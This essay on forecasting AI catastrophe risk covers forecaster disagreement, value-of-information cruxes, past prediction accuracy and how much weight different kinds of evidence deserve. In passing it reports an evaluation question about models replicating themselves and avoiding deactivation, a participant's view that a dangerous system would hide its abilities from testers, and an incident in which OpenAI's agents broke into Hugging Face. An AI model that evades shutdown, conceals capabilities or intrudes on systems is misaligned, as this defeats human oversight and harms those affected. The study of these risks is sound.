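Nora's value of information is 0.2 × 0.0454 + 0.8 × 0.0036, or 0.012, which is 5.5% of her maximum of 0.217. Leo's is only 0.0028, but that is 11% of his maximum, because he has much less uncertainty to resolve.

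Their odds for the event are 1 to 4 and 1 to 9. The compromise is 1 to 6, so *w* is one-seventh. The gap between them is now 0.265 and would be 0.365 if the event happened and 0.224 if it didn't:

VOD = 0.265 − (1/7 × 0.365 + 6/7 × 0.224) ≈ 0.02

Learning the answer to the question should narrow the gap between Nora and Leo by about 8%. They are now 19 percentage points apart. They would be 34.5 points apart if the event happened and 14.5 if it didn't, which gives an expected gap of 17.4 points.

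The expected gap between Nora's and Leo's estimates, in percentage points, shrinks only because they disagree about how likely the event is. Each person's current estimate is the average of their two possible future estimates, weighted by their own probabilities. If Nora and Leo gave the event the same chance, their expected gap would equal their present one. A crux can therefore score well on this measure only if the two sides also disagree about the near future, and most of the questions about 2030 didn't divide them in a way that would shrink the expected gap.

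### The strongest cruxes

The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, or a similar evaluation group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. One of two versions of this question was the top crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a concerned participant and a sceptic.

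In the pair with the median result, whom the organisers call Yael and Blake, the expected gap fell from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Yael's forecast would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and fall to 19.4% if it didn't. Blake's would stay at about 0.2% either way. The expected convergence therefore comes from Yael becoming less worried if METR doesn't find the abilities, and the gap would widen if it does.

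These are the group medians for some of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
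| The median tournament superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of a short list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

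(Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person.)

A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change the median sceptic's view. Among questions resolving by 2030, the one about alignment researchers was the most divisive. Questions on some familiar AI policy topics had no informational value for the median person in either group, including whether the US government would require testing before deployment and whether US economic growth would average 4% a year.

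People in the same group could also interpret an event in opposite ways. If METR found the three abilities, five concerned participants would raise their estimates of the risk by five to 20 percentage points, while another, Ume, would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to pass the test would probably not reveal itself, so a system that showed the abilities would most likely be safe.

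Participants also disagreed on a longer-term question, whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Stella, one of the concerned participants, would lower the probability of catastrophe to 1% if it happened, partly because the question's rules excluded production by AI outside human control, so the growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

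The answers about hypothetical events were also unstable. One question was about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour, which was below their starting estimate. The group had also expected new AI policies to change their views only modestly, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political reaction to AI. With 11 people in each group, the exact ranking of most cruxes is not reliable.

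### Which cruxes have resolved

At least one question appears to have resolved already. It was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The rules left the decision to a panel, but the proof almost certainly qualifies.

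This impressive result should hardly affect the dispute. Judging by the medians, the concerned group would be slightly less worried than if no AI had achieved it. The sceptics had thought it twice as likely as the concerned group had, so it doesn't show that the sceptics underestimated AI in general.

The METR question can't resolve negatively before the end of 2030. An incident such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents isn't enough to resolve it positively, because an evaluator would have to conclude that models have all three abilities.

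The question about alignment researchers is also still open, but one of the five, Paul Christiano, had become more worried by September 2026. If fewer than three of the five halve their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would be about 32%, and the gap with the sceptics would widen.

### The next thousand years

A participant suggested the question about the next thousand years. Besides extinction from AI, it covered a halving of the population and very low well-being, defined as people in the median country rating their lives below 4 out of 10. The rating was about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

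| When one of these harms first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The two groups' totals are close whichever way they are calculated. The published totals of 40% and 30% come from subtracting the last row from 100%. Adding the first three rows gives about 39% for the concerned group and 40% for the sceptics. The methods give different results because the medians don't have to add up to 100%.

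Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the agreement to both the longer period and the wider set of harms, but the two changes had different effects. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's median forecast was more than 160 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms, it was less than five times as high by 2100 and only 1.3 times as high over a thousand years. Widening the question beyond near-total destruction therefore removed most of the gap as a ratio, but increased it from about 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period then cut it to 10 points.

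Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by then AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450 and three sceptics said never.

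The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, and that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% among the concerned group.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what happens after AI becomes very capable, and how quickly. The sceptics were not complacent, and one called even a 1% risk high. But the thousand-year question didn't cover extinction separately, so the groups may disagree about extinction over any period. There is also no evidence that people can forecast a thousand years ahead.

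### Why so few minds changed

Lack of time is a poor explanation for why the sceptics still disagreed, because they spent a median of 80 hours on the project. It is a more plausible explanation for the concerned group, who spent less than half as long and had no matching programme of reading and seminars. The study therefore tested whether sceptics would change their minds after hearing the case for worry more thoroughly than it tested whether the concerned group would change theirs after hearing the case against it.

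Misunderstanding also explains little of the disagreement between the two groups. In a closing survey, each group's account of the other's best arguments mostly matched what the other group wrote. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one notable omission. The concerned group's list began with the argument that survival requires many things to go right, but the sceptics' account of the concerned group's arguments left it out.

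The missing argument matters because it reverses the sceptics' argument. Sceptics tended to list the steps needed for extinction and multiply their probabilities. If five independent steps are each 30% likely, the chance of extinction is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Concerned participants more often listed what had to go right. If survival needs five independent safeguards and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Neither set of inputs looks absurd, but the answers differ by a factor of almost 100, so people who start with different lists can understand each other perfectly without changing their forecasts.

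Which historical examples seem natural depends on what a person expects by default. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the fact that many animals died out after humans arrived. The gap between 2045 and 2450 fits this explanation well. Discussion alone was unlikely to close the gap, because both sides already knew the examples and disagreed about which ones applied.

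The groups' answers about a solution to alignment show that they also differed in how far they trusted long theoretical arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as part of a wider difference in worldview. One commenter on the institute's summary doubted that, because the concerned group might trust such arguments only when the subject is AI. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever kind of evidence they usually prefer. The study covered a single topic, so it can't show whether the difference extends to others.

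A third commenter took the sceptics' resistance as a strong sign that the arguments were inadequate, since people with good forecasting records had heard them and hardly changed their minds. This deserves some weight, but those records come mostly from questions that resolved within two years. They are little evidence of who is right on a question that runs to 2100 and has no close precedent.

The evidence for group loyalty is suggestive, but trust in other people's judgment could also explain it. For each side, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't have changed their estimates at all. If someone whose judgment you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen good evidence, and a sceptic who finds alignment researchers unconvincing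 now has little reason to follow them later. The concerned group gave some weight to the superforecasters' opinions, which counts against pure group loyalty on their side.

Vague questions caused some trouble. One sceptic raised an estimate after realising that a collapse leading to extinction after 2100 would count, then lowered it after calculating that the economic threshold implied the deaths of about 85% of humanity. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that one criterion in the METR question was much harder than the others for models built to run on specialised hardware.

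Forecasters may also interpret probabilities differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. A person asked how confident they are of rolling a star might say one in six, while a person asked whether a star *could* come up might say four in six. If sceptics count only what the evidence supports and concerned forecasters count whatever it doesn't rule out, their numbers will differ even if they know the same facts.

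Unclear definitions can't explain most of the gap. When the organisers asked about a much more concrete event, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median forecast was still 32% among the concerned forecasters and 1% among the sceptics.

The lack of movement looks less unusual when compared with other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars could run studies together to learn when each side's theory held, whereas the AI participants had no experiment that could show them what would happen by 2100.

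One sceptic raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.000001%, without any new evidence. They had estimated a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and a forecast should already include the changes the forecaster expects to make. Joe Carlsmith describes a similar pattern among people who become much more worried about AI each time an impressive model appears. Their reaction makes sense if the progress surprised them, but people who expect to become more worried should already be somewhat more worried now.

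## How past estimates compare with what happened

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy. On AI, both superforecasters and domain experts had expected slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute looked up the probabilities they had given to four AI results that came true:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
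|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each result favours the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65 to 1, but this treats the results as independent, and they probably share one cause, which is that language models improved unexpectedly fast. The experts had a somewhat better picture of AI progress, but even they gave each result less than a 50% chance.

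The superforecasters' predictions about climate technology were more accurate than the experts'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

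Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules. One was to assume that nothing would change, and the other was to extend the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The same rules would fail badly if AI caused a sharp break with the past.

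### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Within the tournament, people who forecast well in the short run were neither more nor less worried about extinction than people who forecast badly. This weakens a common argument for the superforecasters' low estimates, which is that good forecasters tend to think extinction unlikely. The short-run record doesn't support higher estimates either.

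The result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. Luck affects any score based on 38 questions, and luck hides real relationships. Suppose that lasting skill explains only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores, and that the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3. The correlation one should expect to observe is:

0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

With 169 people, chance alone produces correlations between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of cases, so the tournament could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

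The scores also combine questions on very different subjects. Someone who understood AI well and knew nothing about hydrogen could get an average score. A score based only on the AI questions would be more relevant to AI risk, but there were few of them. Anyone who expected fast progress, for any reason, would also have done well on them.

A correlation near zero means that this test doesn't show which side is more accurate, not that both are equally likely to be right about 2100. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and they will test forecasts made eight years ahead instead of three.

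### The milestones from the 2023 survey

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked respondents when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

Two of the tasks that AI was given at least a 50% chance of doing by 2028 were building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help. AI could very probably do both by early 2026. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems that includes fine-tuning a small language model. A score of 1 matches human experts, and Epoch AI gives the best result at the end of 2025 as 1.13. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that by March 2026 AI agents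 had also written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Those jobs would take people weeks or months.

Reaching a milestone two years before its 50% date isn't a clear error, because the forecast gave a substantial chance of an earlier date. The survey's method also pushed some dates too late. The organisers fitted curves that started at the time of the survey, so every task received a future date, including writing a good high-school history essay, which ChatGPT could arguably already do. This may help explain why the 2023 survey gave later dates than the 2016 survey for 15 of the 18 milestones they shared.

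The respondents' clearest error was about advanced mathematics. They expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2050, and the survey's chart shows this among the tasks they thought would take longest, along with proving publishable theorems and wiring a house. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

### Does the Riemann proof count?

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000. Three groups of forecasters had answered questions about such problems, but under different rules:

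| Forecast | What the question requires | Probability or date | Does the proof count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | AI could do it with no further human input | 50% by about 2050 | Not by itself, but it comes close |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a problem or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Yes, on the plain wording |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, on a question opened in 2024 | AI works independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 | No |

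Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026. Because of that help, the proof doesn't meet the "independently" requirement in the Metaculus (2024) question, which had only 17 forecasters. The AI Impacts question is easier to satisfy because it asks what a leading lab could achieve within a year. If AI needed a mathematician's guidance for only part of the Riemann proof, a lab could plausibly get it to solve some famous problem alone by late 2027, more than 20 years before the survey's estimated date.

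LEAP's panelists disagreed about what their question required. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many with low forecasts thought the 2027 and 2030 dates were almost impossible because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. If the question required the prize, the Riemann proof couldn't settle it before late 2028. But the question is whether AI helped to *solve* a problem, and one panelist noted a further condition, that the contribution was "likely not producible without AI". The proof seems to meet both requirements.

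The median expert gave AI alone about the same chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 as the past record implied for anyone. Mathematicians had solved one in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another between September 2025 and the end of 2027 was about 9%, so the experts' 10% was less dismissive of AI than it looks.

Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so one proof can't show that the panel was badly calibrated, but it does count against the panelists who gave low forecasts. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less, so the proof favours the first group by at least five to one. It also contradicts some of the reasons people gave for low forecasts. One specialist wrote that the AI of 2025 seemed unable to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all".

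### Task lengths on METR's benchmark

To measure time horizons, METR fits a curve that predicts an AI model's success rate on a software task from the time the task takes a human expert. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and its 80% horizon is always shorter. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026.

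The LEAP experts forecast an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had nearly reached that before their spring survey closed. In June, METR (2026) ran the full Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to what the model could do.

METR then added much longer tasks. In the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

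If the working week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it can be roughly compared with the LEAP forecast. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of about 5.5. The same ratio would put the best 80% horizon in late 2026 at about seven hours, twice what the experts predicted. The experts expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2028, but both dates now look too late.

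Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) looked back at arguments that had made very fast progress seem plausible that year. On those arguments, the 50% horizon might already have reached eight hours, but it was a little over two.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, may have guessed too low in January 2026 and too high two months later. In January she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, though with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In March she called her forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. A time horizon of one working week in late November falls between the two guesses.

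Success on these tasks is also weaker evidence about ordinary work than the hours suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It quotes an estimate, extrapolated from other benchmarks, that the best 80% horizon was 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work, which works out to about 12 minutes. Some of the gap could come from real tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam considers.

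METR said in its November update that it had asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The LEAP experts probably underestimated the benchmark results, but someone who predicted slow progress on work that requires judgment may have been closer to the truth.

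### A one-year forecast by enthusiasts

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the 421 respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from it above 10%. They were far more worried than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey and expected HLMI much sooner.

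Epoch AI's review compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
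| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but many respondents could use results from OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Two-thirds of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their forecasts after the announcement, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

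The respondents did worse on effects outside the laboratory. Many expected revenue to double or triple, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey's starting figure was also outdated, but tripling the correct one would still have produced only $19 billion. The respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did.

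The survey's benchmark forecasts were accurate, but people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no more accurately than people who expected it later. This is evidence against the reading, which AI Futures Project describes as naive, that the accurate forecasts put the world on track for HLMI in 2030. Someone can predict next year's test scores correctly and still be wrong about how much those tests have to do with replacing human workers.

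### The record of AI builders

Survey participants were all scored on the same questions, with set rules for deciding the answers. Builders' interview remarks can rarely be scored this way, because many have no deadline or clear test. The predictions below had to include a date and something measurable. They come from works that discussed them for other reasons, such as LEAP panelists' explanations and critics' comments. People are more likely to repeat a bold prediction than a dull one, so this set can't show how often builders are right.

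| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025: Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians are close to solving a Millennium problem, within 12 to 18 months | Apparently a miss |
| A company scientist in the interviews by Field's team: AI will complete 40-hour tasks half the time after five more doublings, around spring 2027 | Probably reached by November 2026, several months early |
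| *AI 2027*, a scenario led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2025: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025 | A miss, with about 75% in August and 80.9% at the end of the year |
| Leaders of frontier companies: human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029 | Mostly not yet due |

Hassabis's problem was later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. His 18 months ended in July 2026, and the proof that came four months later was of a different problem and from a rival company. LEAP panelists with high forecasts had treated his remark as strong evidence, while one expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Hassabis was wrong about the details, but his remark was a better guide to November 2026 than the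 president's.

Judgments of how accurate *AI 2027* was depend on the measure. The scenario predicted faster progress on SWE-bench than occurred, and Naam calculates that it overstated the length of real tasks AI can do at OpenAI by a factor of 111. But Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (November 2026), judged that reality was several months ahead of the scenario. He relied on METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

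That estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is still better evidence than a chief executive's remark, because METR had no product to sell and described what was missing.

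Kokotajlo also came 41st of 413 in the 2025 survey, and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project came 10th and 16th. These are good results for people whose scenario many critics regard as alarmist. He and one of the colleagues did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People who use AI every day can be wrong about whether it has just saved them time. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

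The trial is a good reason to doubt builders' estimates of how much AI speeds them up when those estimates are based on experience rather than measurement. Anthropic employees, for example, said in late 2025 that a new model had doubled their productivity. They may have been right, since they had better tools and did different work from the trial's participants.

The 19% figure doesn't describe current tools. METR said in February 2026 that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but that its follow-up trial couldn't measure the benefit reliably. Many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so they declined to take part or didn't submit the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Leaving out those tasks would make AI look less useful than it was.

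### Why fast progress doesn't confirm high risk estimates

AI has advanced faster than most of the tournament's participants expected, and the worried experts came closer than the superforecasters. It is tempting to conclude that the experts were also right about extinction. But an estimate of AI risk combines at least two judgments:

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI) × P(catastrophe, given advanced AI)

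(This assumes that only advanced AI could cause the catastrophe.) Benchmark scores and the Riemann proof are evidence about the first factor. They provide much less evidence about the second, which depends on whether people can control such systems and what they use them for.

Suppose a sceptic and a worried researcher both give advanced AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2050. If it does arrive, the sceptic thinks it has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the researcher thinks 20%. Their overall estimates are therefore 0.3% and 6%. After rapid progress, both raise the chance of advanced AI by 2050 to 90%, and their overall estimates rise to 0.9% and 18%. Both should be three times as worried, but the researcher's estimate is still 20 times the sceptic's, and nothing has happened to show which of them is right about the danger.

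Many real sceptics are in this position. Those in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected very capable AI by 2100 and still thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely, so progress in AI can't refute their view. Progress is stronger evidence against people whose low estimates depended on AI arriving late, as the superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament partly did.

Faster AI progress may also raise the second factor, as LEAP's experts argued. Someone who shares their view should become more worried as progress speeds up, but the speed isn't evidence for or against that view.

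In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This failure of control is better evidence about the second factor than any benchmark score. But it supports the worried side only to the extent that they had thought such an incident more likely than sceptics had.

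## How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

Past accuracy is weak evidence of who is right about catastrophe, so people choose whom to believe on other grounds. Some trust AI builders most, others trust superforecasters or large surveys, and some want governments to ignore all such probabilities.

### What insiders see first

The best reason to trust builders is that they work with systems nobody else has seen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by an unreleased internal system, that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. Outside forecasters who judged AI's mathematical ability from released models were relying on outdated evidence.

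But seeing the model first didn't help OpenAI's staff predict the result. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), they gave the model all six unsolved Millennium problems on 1 September, and its agents worked for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. The staff could have known the answer for only a few days before the company announced it on 8 September.

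Builders know most about what existing systems have already done. Their advantage is smaller when they predict what the next system will be able to do, and smaller still when they predict whether companies and governments will keep it under control. Structured panels can also recruit insiders. LEAP's experts include technical staff at frontier companies, although confidentiality agreements may stop them from fully explaining their forecasts.

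### A good record on other questions

Superforecasters have a long record of scored forecasts, which builders usually lack. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should disregard every estimate of extinction risk from AI. They add that anyone who uses such estimates anyway should prefer those from superforecasters, because earlier research found that trained forecasters outperform specialists.

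Ezra Karger gave the main reply in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, which is that superforecasters earned their records on geopolitical questions in fairly ordinary times. If AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it, those people may be the better guides.

A good record is also almost no evidence of skill with tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. A 95% chance of showing that the first forecaster is better would require about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. An excellent forecaster could therefore overestimate small risks by a factor of thousands without anyone noticing.

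Forecasters can also score well by reading the rules closely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the LEAP reports, explains why he gave AI a 2% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027. His main reason was the Clay Institute's two-year wait, which he read as part of the question. An AI system solved one of the problems in September 2026, but if the organisers read the question as he did, his forecast will probably score very well. Reading rules closely is a real skill, but it's little help in judging whether AI will kill people.

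Karger doesn't choose between the tournament's experts and its superforecasters. He thinks both may be wrong in the same direction, so the true probability of extinction need not lie between 0.38% and 3%. He also describes how self-selection may have skewed both groups. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join. Three superforecasters told him they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong. If such refusals were common, the gap between experts and superforecasters in general is wider than the tournament found.

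His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, admitted that she had expected to trust the superforecasters until she saw that their estimates were lower than her own. She then wanted to give the experts more weight, which made her suspicious of herself. Many readers must feel the same temptation, and the best protection against it is to choose the weights before looking at the answers.

### Asking as many researchers as possible

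A broad survey doesn't depend on who volunteers an opinion in public or can spare three months for a tournament. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that researchers' guesses are informative even if they are poor forecasts. The survey showed that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, although people had often claimed that none did. If none did, the public would have a good reason to relax.

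Narayanan and Kapoor reply that combining many guesses doesn't remove a bias most of the guessers share, such as the belief that AI is powerful, which draws people into the field. They say policymakers should ignore the combined results of such surveys.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Grace calls the survey's figures rough estimates and would rather they led to urgent, more careful analysis than to action based on the exact numbers. The criticism also doesn't undermine her first argument, which depends only on a reliable count of who is worried. Even if the worried researchers are biased, there can still be many of them, and the public may reasonably want to know that.

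### Leaving the probabilities out of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor say there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

There are three ways to justify a probability of AI catastrophe. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Forecasters have compared AI to the extinction of animals and to the Industrial Revolution, but neither shows how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to calculate the probability from a trusted model. This partly works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can estimate from physics how large an impact must be to cause a global disaster. Nobody has such a model for AI, where the outcome depends on technology and politics. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgment,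 which requires a relevant track record that nobody has.

They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that an unexplained 5% isn't such a reason. If a government banned companies from publishing powerful models for anyone to download, the companies and their users would bear the burden, and they could fairly ask where the number came from.

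Policymakers may understand risk estimates differently than forecasters do. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times smaller.

Grace replies that governments can't avoid guessing. She calls policy decisions "big bets on guesses about the future", whether or not anyone writes the guesses down. A government that leaves AI unregulated is betting that the danger is small or that regulation would do more harm. She would rather use the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

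Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice illustrates her point. They oppose restricting AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The same reader asked whether those policies would be enough if the risk were high.

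Grace is right that some judgment about the danger is unavoidable, but that doesn't make a survey median accurate enough to multiply by billions of lives, the use that most worries Narayanan and Kapoor. They don't object to forecasting in general and accept forecasts of benchmarks and economic effects. Narayanan is also an author of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, along with Karger.

### Giving more weight to experts who pass a test

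Nuclear safety researchers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when experts disagreed widely about the risks of reactors. One solution, Roger Cooke's classical model, weights experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke 2018) describes how it works.

For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The first and last form a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The organisers include calibration questions from the same field and give each expert two scores:

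- Statistical accuracy, *C*, is the probability of results at least as bad as the expert's if the expert's stated percentiles were right.
- Information, *I*, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.

In outline, the weight of expert *e* is:

w_e = (C_e × I_e) / (sum of C × I over all experts who reach the cutoff)

An expert whose accuracy is below the cutoff gets a weight of zero. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

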